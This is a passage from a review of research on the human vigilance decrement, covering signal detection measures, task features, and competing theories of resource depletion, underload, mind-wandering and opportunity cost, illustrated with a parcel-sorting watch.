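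Event rate became central to the field because it seemed to resolve a disagreement from 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory found that people grew more cautious and Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they grew less sensitive. Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965 with a flash every 3.5 seconds. The signal was a slightly brighter flash, and people answered yes or no to every flash and said whether they were sure. Broadbent and Gregory again found no sign of a fall in sensitivity (d′), and suggested that it falls only in tasks that require difficult sensory adjustments. *The vigilance decrement* rejects this explanation because Mackworth and Taylor had found a decline at every level of difficulty they tried, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range.

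In 1965 Jane Mackworth found that sensitivity (d′) to brighter flashes fell during the watch when the background flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. In 1968 she compared Norman Mackworth's jumping clock with her own, whose hand moved continuously and occasionally paused. Sensitivity fell only with the continuous hand, so the decrement Norman Mackworth found with the jumping clock, the most famous in the field, may not have involved any loss of sensitivity.

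In 1977, Parasuraman and Davies sorted published tasks by four features: the sense used, the number of sources to watch, the event rate, and whether the task was successive or simultaneous. In a successive task, the watcher must compare each event with a remembered standard, while a simultaneous task displays everything needed for the comparison. Sensitivity declined only in successive tasks with a high event rate (at least 24 events a minute), and not in all of those. The sense used and the number of sources did not seem to matter.

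In 1979, Parasuraman tested listeners with sounds at 15 or 30 a minute. In the simultaneous task, every event was a burst of noise and the signal was a tone within the burst. In the successive task, every event was a tone and the signal was a slightly louder one. He doubled the number of signals at the faster rate so that the same proportion of events were signals. Over three 15-minute blocks, hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, but sensitivity (d′) fell only in the successive task at the faster rate.

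d′ might not have fallen in the simultaneous task because it involved finding a tone in noise, so Parasuraman ran a second experiment with pairs of flashing lights. In the successive version, the signal was a slight dimming of both lights. In one simultaneous version, only one light dimmed, and in another, a small circle appeared in one light. Again, d′ fell only in the successive task.

*The vigilance decrement* questions whether memory is the reason. The brain responds less to a repeated stimulus, and a slightly louder tone closely resembles the tones before it, whereas a tone in noise is a different kind of sound from noise alone. The second experiment partly answers this objection, because a display with one of its two lights dimmer also closely resembles the normal display.

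Another possibility is that comparing something with memory takes longer. Experimenters usually count a late answer as a miss, which penalizes the slower task. In *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* (2018), Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues showed 60 students 30 pairs of colored letters a minute for 40 minutes. Half had to remember a particular combination, a red "p" with a blue "d", while the other half judged whether the two letters differed in shape or color. The researchers first adjusted the display time for each person so that both groups began at about the same level. The groups' declines then differed only when the researchers set a deadline for answers. The time allowed for a response is therefore part of what makes a real watch difficult. For example, if a reject button works only while a parcel is in front of the watcher, a correct decision made too slowly becomes a miss.

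### Sensory or symbolic signals

In their 1995 analysis, See and colleagues also distinguished sensory signals from symbolic ones, which they called cognitive. Sensory signals differ from other events physically, for example in brightness or loudness. Symbolic signals depend on the identity or meaning of letters and numbers, as in a task where people had to spot a zero among blurry digits.

On the same standardized scale as the average loss of 0.73, the median was only 0.55, because a few conditions had very large losses, including one near 5. The size of the loss depended on event rate, type of comparison and type of material together:

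- In successive tasks with sensory signals, the predicted loss rose from near zero at 5 events a minute to about 1.0 at 60.
- In simultaneous tasks with symbolic signals, it rose from near zero to about 0.5.
- In simultaneous sensory tasks and successive symbolic tasks, it became slightly smaller as events came faster.

The first of these results fits Parasuraman's scheme, but the second does not. See and colleagues concluded that sensitivity losses were much more widespread than the scheme allowed.

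The symbolic results deserve the least confidence. Gyles and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment in which people watched pairs of digits. Detection fell during the watch when the signal was any pair that differed by no more than one, but improved when the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14. Another laboratory could not reproduce the improvement. Some supposedly symbolic tasks also use signals that are hard to see. In one, people looked for lowercase letters among capitals, and the decline was larger when other letters crowded the display or the target letters appeared away from the center.

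d′ is also a questionable measure in these tasks. People don't confuse a clearly printed 3 with an 8 because of noise in the eye, so errors with legible digits are more likely to be slips or guesses, which the bell-curve model behind d′ does not describe. Someone designing a watch over log entries is safer focusing on legibility and a clear rule than on whether the task counts as successive.

### How much of this survives the false-alarm floor

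The floor effect probably inflated the average loss that See and colleagues reported, but it does not easily explain the whole pattern. It should distort results most in easy tasks, where people make almost no false alarms, yet they found larger losses in more demanding tasks, where overall sensitivity was lower.

Mackworth and Taylor's result is also fairly safe from this problem. Most of their conditions produced plenty of false alarms, and d′ fell even when people had to make a forced choice, which removes the effect of the criterion. Lapses could still have contributed, since someone who isn't looking can only guess. Parasuraman's second experiment is more exposed to the problem than his first, because it relied on simple key presses instead of confidence ratings.

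The best modern evidence conflicts with See's analysis. The 356-person experiment found no loss of sensitivity in a fast sensory task, close to the conditions in which the analysis predicts the largest loss. A designer can still expect people to miss more signals in a fast watch that relies on memory, but it is much less certain that they miss them because they get worse at telling signals from other events.

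### Salience, sense, place and time

Making signals more salient is usually the most valuable change, because it reduces both misses and false alarms, which no change in the watcher's criterion can do. Suppose one miss is as bad as 28 false alarms, as in the table. With the watcher using the best criterion in each case, raising d′ from 2.5 to 4.0 would increase the hit rate from 77 to 95 percent and reduce false alarms from 24 an hour to about 6.

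*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that stronger signals also make performance steadier over time. In one experiment with sound pulses, abruptly raising the volume halfway through the session improved detection for the rest of it. Longer signals help too, with diminishing returns up to about four seconds.

People generally detect sounds better than sights or touches, and their performance declines less with sounds. Part of the reason may be that a watcher can look away from a screen but can't easily stop hearing. When experimenters kept people from looking away from a visual display, performance rose to the level usual for sounds. Presenting the same signal to both eyes and ears works better than presenting it to either alone.

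People perform worse when they are uncertain where a signal will appear. They concentrate on the places where signals are most likely and watch the others less closely. Uncertainty about timing also lowers performance. People are faster and more accurate when signals come at regular intervals, although few real signals do. Rapid events, irregular events and uncertain locations all lower performance more in successive tasks than in simultaneous ones.

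Adding displays has had inconsistent effects. Jerison found in 1963 that when people watched three displays, their performance began to decline from the first signal. Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, but the watchers missed many signals throughout.

### A checklist for one watch

Suppose the 600 events an hour are parcels on a belt at a sorting depot. One in a hundred bulges more than the depot allows, and the watcher must stop it. The parcels are evenly spaced, and each is in view for four seconds.

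| Feature to check | The parcel watch | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Signal probability | 1 percent, with no immediate feedback | Strong pressure toward caution |
| Event rate | 10 a minute, evenly spaced | Slow, with time to rest between parcels |
| Comparison | With a remembered limit (successive) | More vulnerable if the belt speeds up |
| Material | Sensory | Depends on how well the bulge shows |
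| Salience | A slight bulge, in view for four seconds | Enough time, but a weak signal |
| Sense | Sight only | The watcher can look away |
| Place | Always the same spot | Favorable |
| Time | Bad parcels come unpredictably | Unfavorable |

The depot's main problem is that bad parcels are rare and differ only slightly from good ones. If d′ is 2.5, a watcher who catches 95 percent of the bad parcels will also stop about 117 good ones an hour, or one in five. Management would probably not tolerate that for long. Better lighting or a side view that made the bulge more obvious could help far more than telling the watcher to be careful. If the change raised d′ to 4.0, the watcher could catch the same 95 percent while stopping only five or six good parcels an hour.

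The depot should also be wary of speeding up the belt. At 30 parcels a minute, the watch would fall into the fast, successive, sensory group, in which See and colleagues found the largest losses. A bar across the belt at the maximum permitted height would make the comparison simultaneous, because the watcher could see the limit instead of having to remember it. A faster belt would still leave less time to look at each parcel and stop it.

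## Finding the cause: too much demand or too little

Suppose the watcher at the parcel depot catches fewer bulging parcels after half an hour. If watching has exhausted the watcher's attention, the depot should lighten the job by making bulges easier to see, slowing the belt and removing other duties. If the job has bored the watcher, the depot should make it more interesting, perhaps with more variety or a second task. The wrong remedy could do harm, because a second task would drain a tired watcher further and a slower belt would give a bored one even less to attend to.

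Psychologists call these two explanations overload and underload. They have argued about them in one form or another since Norman Mackworth's clock tests.

### The resource account

Most overload theorists hold that a vigil uses up attentional resources, meaning a limited capacity for mental work. Their argument has four steps:

1. Watching for rare signals is demanding, because the watcher must judge every event, including the 99 in 100 that need no response.
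2. Each judgment draws on a limited supply of attentional resources.
3. Events keep coming, so the supply has no chance to recover during the vigil.
4. As the supply shrinks, the watcher processes events less well and misses more signals.

The first step contradicts the view, held by researchers for decades, that vigils are easy and that performance falls because people are understimulated. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviews evidence against that view from task types, workload ratings, brain measures and stress. People rate vigils as hard work, but their ratings cannot show that they ran out of mental capacity, so the later steps need other evidence. If those steps are right, performance should decline more steeply when each judgment is harder or when a second task competes for the same capacity, and rest should restore it.

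Performance seems to decline faster when the judgments are harder. In *Signal salience and the mindlessness theory of vigilance* (2008), William Helton and Joel Warm had 176 people watch for signals of either high or low salience. Salience affected both how well people did overall and how fast their performance declined.

Growing caution could produce the same pattern without any loss of capacity. If everyone's criterion rises from 0.5 to 0.9 during the watch while sensitivity stays the same, hits fall from 93 to 86 percent for a clear signal (d′ of 4.0) and from 69 to 54 percent for a faint one (d′ of 2.0). The drop for the faint signal is about twice as large, so a steeper fall in hits on a harder task is weak evidence of depletion.

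The results for memory load are mixed. *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) describes an experiment by Caggiano and Parasuraman in which people watched for signals in certain positions while holding something in memory. Detection fell over time when the memory task was spatial but not when it was verbal, which suggests that the vigil and the spatial task drew on the same mental resources. In Helton and Russell's earlier experiments, both kinds of memory load worsened the decline, and spatial load caused some extra interference. Hemmerich and colleagues cite other work that found no effect even when the two tasks used the same kind of material.

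Performance also does not always decline faster on tasks that require a comparison with memory. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) describes an experiment by Desmond and colleagues with pairs of digits. Performance fell more steeply when people compared the sizes of two digits on the screen than when they compared each pair with the one before. In *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (Curley, Rhodes and colleagues, 2026), 30 people compared two lines either with each other or with a remembered length. The researchers expected more false alarms in the memory version but found fewer. Their computer simulations suggest that keeping the standard length in mind prepares people for the next pair of lines.

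Gartenberg and colleagues also tracked eye movements in their study, in which the two groups' declines differed only when late answers counted as misses. As the task went on, people took longer to look from one letter to the other, and longer still to respond after seeing the second. The slowing was similar whether or not the task relied on memory. That looks more like a general disruption of processing than the depletion of a separate supply of mental resources for memory.

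### Recovery after rest

The best evidence for depletion comes from varying what people do during a break. In Helton and Russell's second experiment, 521 students watched small ovals appear every 1.2 seconds and pressed a key when one was slightly farther than usual from the center. After about three and a half minutes, the students spent just under two minutes in one of five ways and then returned to the ovals. The table shows their discrimination (A′) and response times just before and just after this interval.

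| Activity between the two watches | Change in A′ | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Resting, with a countdown to the restart | +0.053 | 12 ms faster |
| Matching letters from memory | +0.024 | 4 ms slower |
| Watching for a rare letter | +0.004 | 25 ms slower |
| Matching positions from memory | −0.011 | 18 ms slower |
| Continuing to watch the ovals | −0.043 | 41 ms slower |

Only the students who rested showed clear improvement on both measures. This is hard to reconcile with a simple boredom theory, because a memory task that changes from moment to moment should relieve monotony better than a countdown. Helton and Russell concede that resting students may have daydreamed, which could have relieved the monotony. But they argue that daydreaming would not explain the order of the other activities.

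In an earlier experiment with 266 students, accuracy (A′) fell by about 0.025 both in those who switched to the letter watch and in those who continued with the ovals, but responses slowed less in those who switched.

Caution alone can lower A′, so the rest break may have made the students more willing to respond rather than restoring their ability to discriminate. Either change could explain their faster responses. The watch was also extremely short and busy, with signals making up 18 percent of events. An hour at the depot, where the watcher can relax between parcels, might tire people differently.

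### Whether "resource" is a circular explanation

Critics have long said that the resource account explains nothing. If the only sign that resources have run low is a drop in detection, then attributing the drop to low resources just restates the result. In 1984 David Navon asked in the title of a paper whether resources were "a theoretical soup stone", after the folk tale in which a stone gets credit for a soup flavored entirely by other ingredients.

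The problem is worse if there are several kinds of resource. A theorist can then say that two tasks share a resource whenever they interfere and use different ones whenever they don't. Gartenberg and colleagues find some of this circularity in the evidence for a separate memory resource, because much of that evidence comes from the same contrast between successive and simultaneous tasks that the resource is supposed to explain.

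Helton and Russell predicted in advance that the more an activity overlapped with the oval task, the worse people would do on that task afterward. They therefore expected people to do best after rest, followed by letter matching, then the letter watch and position matching in either order, and worst after continuous watching. Five activities can be ranked in 120 orders, and the prediction allowed only two. The results matched one of the two for accuracy and the other for response time. Helton and Russell put the probability of a match by chance at 2 in 120, or 1.7 percent.

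That figure exaggerates how risky the prediction was. Almost anyone would expect resting to be best and carrying on without a break to be worst. With those two places fixed, the other three activities can fall in six orders, two of which fit the prediction, so the chance of a lucky match is one in three. The experiment shows that researchers can test a resource theory if they say beforehand which tasks share which resources, but it does not yet show that they have identified the right ones.

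Helton and Russell also reject the idea that the resource is willpower. Some critics had equated their theory with "ego depletion", the claim that any effort of self-control drains one general reserve. In the resource account, the loss depends on which mental processes the vigil uses and how heavily.

### Looking for the resource in the brain

Another way to avoid the circular argument is to identify something physical that runs low. The obvious candidate is glucose, the brain's main fuel, which the blood delivers. Guidetti and colleagues cite studies by Hitchcock and by Shaw in which blood flow in the brain slowed as detection fell. But a brain doing less work needs less blood, so the flow could also slow because the watcher has stopped paying attention.

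Guidetti and colleagues go further and say the resource is glycogen, a stored form of glucose. Cells called astrocytes hold small reserves of it and can supply nearby neurons when the blood does not deliver enough glucose. Neurons can use at most 85 percent of this reserve. A faster stream of events should use up the reserve sooner, which would explain why faster watches are harder. They cite as support a cybersecurity watch in which people did worse at higher event rates. That result fits the glycogen theory, but also every other theory in which more events mean more work.

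Hemmerich and colleagues describe a variant in which the brain draws on its glycogen reserve when the task seems worth it. This could explain why performance sometimes recovers briefly late in a watch. It could also explain why researchers have found no effect of low blood sugar on sustained attention, since glycogen might make up the shortage. But if the reserve can compensate for any shortage, the theory is nearly impossible to refute until someone measures glycogen during a vigil.

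The speed of the changes is another difficulty for the idea that monitoring depletes a mental resource. In Helton and Russell's second experiment, accuracy fell within four minutes and recovered fully after less than two minutes of rest. Supporters of the idea have to show that the resource can run down and build up again that quickly.

Another proposal is that the brain limits long periods of intense activity to protect itself from damage, and that people feel this limit as effort. Watchers would then ease off while they still had energy left, which would explain both why the work feels hard and why they recover quickly. Hemmerich and colleagues think all these energy proposals need more evidence, and none of them yet includes anything that someone running a watch could measure.

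### The underload account

Early underload theorists argued that a dull task doesn't stimulate the watcher enough, so arousal falls and the watcher becomes drowsy and misses signals. Their theory could not explain why people find vigils tiring and stressful.

In 1997 Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and colleagues proposed a version that did not depend on drowsiness. They argued that people need a supervisory system in the brain to keep their attention on a goal. An eventful task helps by continually reminding them what they are supposed to be doing. In a vigil, the events are nearly all alike and signals are far apart, so the watcher has to keep the goal in mind without those reminders. As the supervisory system weakens, the watcher begins to handle events automatically and responds to a signal as if it were any other event. Robertson and colleagues called this state mindlessness.

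Robertson's group designed the SART, in which people respond to everything except a rare target, to encourage such automatic responding. People who described themselves as absentminded made more errors on it. In an earlier study by Grubb and colleagues, absentminded people detected as many signals as others did on an ordinary vigilance task, but rated it as more demanding.

Later theorists attributed the decrement to mind-wandering instead of mindlessness. They argued that attention withdrawn from the task turns to the watcher's own thoughts, such as plans, memories or worries. This made the theory easier to test, because researchers can interrupt people and ask what they were just thinking about.

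These thought probes show clearly that off-task thinking becomes more frequent as a task goes on. *Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance* (2025) reports this increase in a meta-analysis of individual participants' data, based on a search that located 68 research reports. *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (2024) links the increase to declining performance on tasks that require sustained attention.

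Martínez-Pérez, Baños and colleagues (2021), in *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering*, tested 30 young adults for 18 minutes on the SART and 18 minutes on the PVT, a week apart. A probe appeared about every 50 seconds. People said they were off task on 68 percent of probes in the PVT, where they only had to react to a red circle, and on 48 percent in the more demanding SART. About 38 percent of the off-task reports in the PVT and 24 percent in the SART were deliberate.

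The easier task therefore produced more mind-wandering, as the underload account predicts. But mind-wandering was only loosely related to performance. In the PVT, it rose between the first and second quarters of the session and then leveled off, while reaction times kept getting longer.

### Whether wandering thoughts cause the misses

As in the search for a T among L shapes, how well people have just performed may affect what they say about their thoughts. *Mind-Wandering or Task-Unrelated Thought Reports May Be a Response to Performance* (2025) tested this with a SART in which the digits appeared in ascending order, over and over. For one group, the last digit was an out-of-sequence 3, shown when people expected a digit that required a key press. About 80 percent of them pressed by mistake. A comparison group saw the expected digit.

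The two groups did the same task until that last digit. Both then rated what they had been thinking about when it appeared, on a 100-point scale where 100 meant entirely off task. The group that saw the surprise 3 averaged 49, and the comparison group averaged 40. Apparently some people noticed a mistake, or a near mistake, and concluded that their minds must have been elsewhere. The effect was small and imprecise, plausibly anywhere from about 1 to 17 points, so it could inflate the link between mind-wandering and errors without accounting for all of it.

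A better test is to make people's minds wander and see whether they miss more signals. The same paper describes a 1966 experiment in which Antrobus and colleagues gave male students a false news report implying that they could be drafted to fight in Vietnam. The students later reported more thoughts unrelated to the task, but the news had no significant effect on their vigilance. This counts against the idea that distracting thoughts directly cause misses. However, one old experiment with a single, unusually alarming distraction is not conclusive, since alarm might also have made the students more alert.

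### Experiments that compare the two accounts

Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, tested whether making a vigil more mindless would also make it less effortful. Sixty-four students played factory inspectors for 50 minutes. Every three seconds they saw an image of a part, shown as a large dot with a smaller one on each side. In 5 percent of images the part was damaged, with one of the small dots too far out. Half the students pressed a key for damaged parts. The other half pressed for good parts and did nothing for damaged ones, as in the SART, so they made the same key press for about 19 of every 20 images.

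If routine responding makes people mindless, the second group should have found the task less demanding. But the two groups rated their workload almost identically, and much higher than students who spent four minutes sorting cards. Both groups also became more distressed and worried more about how well they were doing. Detection fell in both groups, but less in the second, which was supposed to be more mindless. The second group also rejected 16 percent of good parts, compared with 3 percent in the first.

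These results count against the original mindlessness theory, though less decisively than the paper's title suggests. Only 16 students in each group rated workload, and 16 others rated stress. With groups that small, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about one standard deviation. Students in both groups also ended the vigil less engaged than normal, which is what boredom would produce. Guidetti and colleagues point out that mindlessness theorists can explain the effort as the hard work of pulling one's attention back to a dull task.

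In *Attention lapses and behavioural microsleeps during tracking, psychomotor vigilance, and dual tasks*, Buckley, Helton and colleagues (2016) added a second task instead. Twenty-three well-rested adults spent 30 minutes on the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT), 30 minutes following a moving disk with a joystick, and 30 minutes doing both at once. They counted lapses in the PVT and used video and joystick records to count microsleeps, in which a person's eyes closed and their tracking stopped for 0.5 to 15 seconds.

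The typical participant had 3 lapses in the PVT alone and 15 when doing both tasks. Lapses also increased faster in the combined task and kept increasing throughout, while in the PVT alone they stopped increasing after about 15 minutes. The researchers subtracted 34 milliseconds from responses in the combined task to allow for its extra complexity. That may be too little for moments when the disk changed direction just as the signal came, so some of the 15 lapses may have been delays from doing two things at once. But a fixed delay would not explain why the lapses kept increasing.

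Microsleeps, by contrast, dropped from 51 in the tracking task alone to 5 when people did both tasks, though two people accounted for 32 of the 51. The second task seems to have kept people awake but made them attend less well to the signals. Both theories may therefore be right, with overload explaining the poorer attention and underload explaining the microsleeps.

Other experiments have found that more demand helps. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one in which people did better on two tasks at once than on a single task. In others they cite, performance improved when the task had more steps or when the signals varied more in appearance, even though the variation made the signals harder to recognize. In 2011 Ariga and Lleras reported that brief, rare switches to another goal prevented the decline. Helton and Russell argued in response a year later that such breaks may not keep people focused.

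Some theorists combine the two accounts by proposing that a moderate load is best. Hemmerich's group found a pronounced decline with low and high loads and none with an intermediate one, but has not always been able to repeat the result. The idea is plausible but too easy to fit to any finding, because a supporter can say that the original load was too low if more demand helps, or already high enough if it hurts. To test the idea, an experimenter would have to predict the best level in advance.

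### What SART errors measure

Much of the evidence for mindlessness and mind-wandering comes from the SART, so it matters whether its errors show inattention. People usually mistakenly press at 30 to 50 percent of the rare targets, according to *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task*, and those who respond faster make more of these errors. A person who presses at a 3 may not have taken in the digit, or may have recognized it too late to stop.

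Researchers call the first possibility perceptual decoupling, meaning that attention has detached from the screen. If the errors come from haste instead, making people wait before they respond should reduce them. Earlier experiments had shown that it does, but the digit usually stays on the screen for 250 milliseconds, so a delay might also give people whose minds have wandered time to return their attention to the digit.

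Bedi, Russell and Helton (2024), in *Perceptual decoupling or trigger happiness*, therefore cut the display to 50 milliseconds, about the shortest time in which people can reliably recognize a digit. A delay still reduced errors. An image can persist briefly in visual memory, so in a second experiment, *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely* (2024), the same researchers immediately replaced each digit with a pattern of lines that erased any trace of it. Some of the 78 participants responded immediately, and others waited for a cue 450 milliseconds after the digit appeared. Two further groups, one with the delay and one without, reversed the task by pressing only for the 3.

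In the standard task, people wrongly pressed at 38 percent of the 3s without the delay and at 26 percent with it. The delay made them more cautious and had no clear effect on d′. In the reversed task, people pressed at fewer than 1 percent of the digits they were supposed to ignore, and the delay changed neither d′ nor the criterion. The researchers concluded that people make most SART errors because they are too ready to press, and that decoupling is rare if it happens at all.

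The first conclusion is much better supported than the second. Waiting reduced the errors by about a third, but people who had waited still pressed at a quarter of the 3s, and haste explains those errors less convincingly. The evidence that d′ stayed the same was also weak, because the data were only about three times as likely if the delay had no effect as if it had one. Each person saw 225 digits in a little over four minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens later in a long watch.

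Shelat and Giesbrecht (2025) replied with a commentary under almost the same title, changing "unlikely" to "likely". They relied on two earlier studies. In 2008 Smallwood and colleagues recorded the P300, a brain response that appears about 300 milliseconds after a relevant event and reflects how much attention the event receives. The P300 was smaller when people made SART errors and when they said their minds had wandered. In 2019 deBettencourt and colleagues inserted occasional memory questions into a SART and found that people remembered the colors of the items less well after an error.

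A person might remember less after an error because the error was distracting. To rule this out, deBettencourt and colleagues used response times to predict when attention was slipping, and tested memory at those moments, after ordinary events without errors. Memory was still worse, which is good evidence that people process the display less fully at some moments than at others. It does not show that they failed to recognize the digit, because a person can see a 3 and still have a weaker brain response or a poorer memory for color.

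In the 2025 experiment with the out-of-sequence 3, about 73 percent of people could name the last digit afterward, whether or not they had wrongly pressed the key. But those who pressed had responded much faster to the digit before, taking 263 milliseconds compared with 421 for those who didn't. At least in that task, the people who made the error seem to have responded too hastily rather than failed to see the digit.

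The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Bedi and colleagues mainly asked what causes most of the errors, while Shelat and Giesbrecht asked whether decoupling happens at all. Shelat and Giesbrecht accept that the errors have other causes and recommend relying less on errors to measure lapses of attention. For someone choosing a test, a high error rate on the SART is poor evidence that a person will miss bulging parcels. It may be better evidence of how someone will do in a job where they click "accept" on nearly everything and must occasionally stop themselves.

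### What each account leaves unexplained

The biggest problem for the resource account is that off-task thought increases during a watch. Daydreaming also takes mental capacity, so watchers whose capacity was running out should daydream less over time. Resource-control theory avoids this problem by assuming that capacity stays constant but people lose control over how it is used. The resource account also has difficulty explaining the experiments in which extra variety improved performance, and the results of *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, which found no loss of sensitivity in a fast and difficult watch. A defender can reply that depletion causes lapses rather than making every judgment less precise, but then depletion is hard to distinguish from inattention.

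The underload account does not easily explain why a bare countdown restored performance better than more interesting activities did, or why a second task multiplied lapses in well-rested people. Researchers also disagree about what it predicts. Buckley and colleagues took it to predict fewer lapses on a more demanding task, whereas Guidetti and colleagues summarized it as predicting that the decrement should stay the same or grow.

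The cause is hard to find partly because "demand" covers several different things. A fainter signal, a list to remember, a joystick to steer and a more varied set of parcels all make a job more demanding, but only some of them make it more interesting. The depot can make the bulge easier to see and schedule real breaks without knowing which account is right, since breaks should help both tired and bored watchers. A second duty is riskier because it would probably make an alert watcher miss more parcels, though it might help on a night shift if watchers are nodding off.

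## Finding the cause: weaker control and a choice to spend less effort

According to several theories of the decrement, the watcher at the parcel depot misses more bulging parcels after an hour because less of their mental capacity goes to the parcels, even though they may have as much capacity as at the start. In some of these theories, the watcher gradually loses control over attention. In others, the watcher decides, usually without noticing, that the job no longer deserves as much effort.

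### Resource-control theory

Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed resource-control theory in 2015. They assumed that a person's attentional capacity is constant and that the mind drifts to its own concerns unless executive control, the ability to keep a goal in mind and act on it, holds it on the task. In their account, this control weakens during a watch, so daydreams take up more of the capacity and the person detects fewer signals.

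The theory is less clear about why control weakens. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a version in which people process the display with less effort as they adjust to how rare signals are. In Curley and colleagues' version, a demanding watch strains control and people turn to their own thoughts for relief. The depot would need to know which is right, because more frequent signals should help in the first case and an easier task should help in the second.

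Early tests went against the theory. Zholdassova and colleagues found no loss of control over a session, although they used a task on which people usually improve with practice. In *Does Depleting Self-Control Result in Poorer Vigilance Performance?*, Satterfield and colleagues had some people do a typing task that demanded self-control before a vigil, while others did ordinary typing. The two groups performed equally well over the vigil.

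Neither study measured the two declines together. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (Luna, Tortajada and colleagues, 2022) did, using existing data from 617 people who had taken the ANTI-Vea, the composite arrow task, for 33 minutes without a break. About half had taken it in a laboratory and half online. The researchers measured control by comparing responses when the side arrows pointed the same way as the central arrow and when they pointed the opposite way. The difference is larger when people are worse at ignoring the side arrows.

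Among the 589 people in the final analysis, control and hits both declined, but the correlation between the two declines was only −0.14. Loss of control therefore accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in how fast people's hits fell. Hits fell more steeply in the third of people whose control weakened most than in the third whose control held steady or improved, but they fell in both groups. A separate set of 340 people showed the same difference. If weakening control were the main cause, people who kept their control should have kept detecting signals.

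Noise in the slopes could make the observed correlation weaker than the true one. If both slopes had a reliability of 0.3, for example, a true correlation of −0.47 would appear as −0.14. Luna and colleagues did find very low reliability for the slope of control. But even a strong correlation would not show that losing control causes misses, since someone who stops trying would both lose control and miss more.

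### The opportunity-cost model

Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that people reduce their effort when something else seems more worthwhile. Applied to a vigil, their opportunity-cost model has four steps:

1. Attention and working memory can serve only a few tasks at a time, but using them does not wear them out.
2. While they serve the watch, the watcher gives up other uses for them, such as planning dinner. The value of the best alternative is the cost of watching.
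3. The watcher continually compares the value of the watch with this cost, mostly without being aware of it.
4. When the alternative becomes more valuable, the watcher feels the watch as an effort, and attention moves to the alternative.

When signals are rare, this comparison is especially likely to favor daydreaming. In the running example, a signal comes once every ten minutes on average. Suppose the watcher catches 77 percent of signals while paying attention and none while daydreaming. A minute of attention then gains 0.077 hits on average, so daydreaming is the better choice if the watcher values a minute of it at more than a thirteenth of a hit. If 10 percent of events were signals, a minute of daydreaming would have to be worth more than about three-quarters of a hit to be the better choice. The comparison depends on what a hit is worth to the watcher, which may be much less than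 it is worth to the depot.

The model can explain a decline only if the balance also shifts during the watch. The novelty may wear off, or the watcher may gradually learn how rare signals are. Someone who expects 5 percent of events to be signals and then learns that only 1 percent are has reason to value each minute of attention a fifth as much. Unless researchers specify such changes in advance, they can use the model to explain any decline by supposing that the alternatives became more attractive.

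Under the model, a higher reward should improve performance immediately, even late in a watch, and a phone within reach should make the decline steeper. The model can also explain why a bare countdown restored performance better than other activities did in Helton and Russell's experiment, because people can think about whatever they like during a countdown but not while matching letters. The benefit of rest is therefore weaker evidence for depletion than it first appears.

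Some lapses in attention might be good strategy. *Attention when you need* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to model a watcher who learns by trial and error when to attend. Alternating between high and low attention can be the best strategy, depending mainly on how effort rises with the level of attention. Switching between full attention and none takes less effort than holding a steady middle level if full attention takes less than twice the effort of half attention, but more effort if it takes more than twice. This explains why attention fluctuates, but a steady decline still requires a change in the effort needed or in the watcher's expectations.

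### Adaptive gain theory

Aston-Jones and Cohen's adaptive gain theory (2005) describes one way the brain might make such a shift. The locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem, releases norepinephrine, a chemical that makes other brain cells more responsive. While a task seems worthwhile, these cells have moderate baseline activity and fire in short bursts when something relevant happens, which strengthens the response to it. When the task no longer seems worthwhile, the baseline rises and the bursts shrink. The person then responds more readily to everything, including things unrelated to the task, and is more likely to find something better to do.

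A very low baseline also impairs performance, because the person is drowsy. Under this theory, then, people can monitor poorly because they are drowsy or because they are restless. A reward should help in both cases by making the task seem more worthwhile, but extra stimulation should help only people who are drowsy. The theory is hard to test from performance alone, because either too much or too little activity can explain a miss.

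Evidence on motivation favors both theories over strict depletion. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes studies by Drody and colleagues and by Schwartzman and colleagues in which greater motivation and interest slowed the growth of media multitasking and mind-wandering and reduced the decline in performance. In an experiment that Luna and colleagues cite, an unexpected payment after an hour partly restored performance. This recovery cannot have come from capacity that the watchers had already used up. But they may still have had less capacity than at the start, if they had been holding some in reserve.

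### Whether a middle level of load prevents the decline

Luna, Barttfeld and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive load mitigates the executive but not the arousal vigilance decrement*, reported the result that seemed to favor a moderate load. They tested 96 students, 24 to a group. Earlier experiments had often compared quite different tasks, but here everyone saw the same ANTI-Vea displays and only the instructions differed. Some students responded only to out-of-line arrows, some only to the running counter, and some to both. The researchers also compared them with people from an earlier study who had done the full triple task, which includes reporting the direction of the central arrow.

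Hits fell over time in the single and triple tasks, but the dual task largely prevented the decline. Load did not change how much reactions to the counter slowed. Mental fatigue rose most in students who watched only for out-of-line arrows. Depletion does not easily explain this, because they had less to do than students with two or three tasks. Young and Stanton's proposal that attentional capacity expands and shrinks with a task's demands could explain the benefit of the dual task.

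*HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* (Hemmerich, Lupiáñez and Martín-Arévalo, 2024) did not replicate the result. The researchers gave 120 new people the single or dual task, with half of each group receiving mild electrical stimulation of the brain and half a sham version. They had predicted that hits would not decline in the dual task, but hits declined about equally in both tasks, including among people who received only the sham. In data from 120 earlier participants, those who did the triple task without real stimulation had the steepest decline.

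The steeper decline in the triple task is weaker evidence of overload than it looks. Hit rates started at 82 percent in the triple task and about 95 percent in the easier tasks, and the same increase in caution lowers the hit rate more when it starts lower. The researchers also found that sensitivity fell in the triple task, but they measured it with A′, which caution alone can lower.

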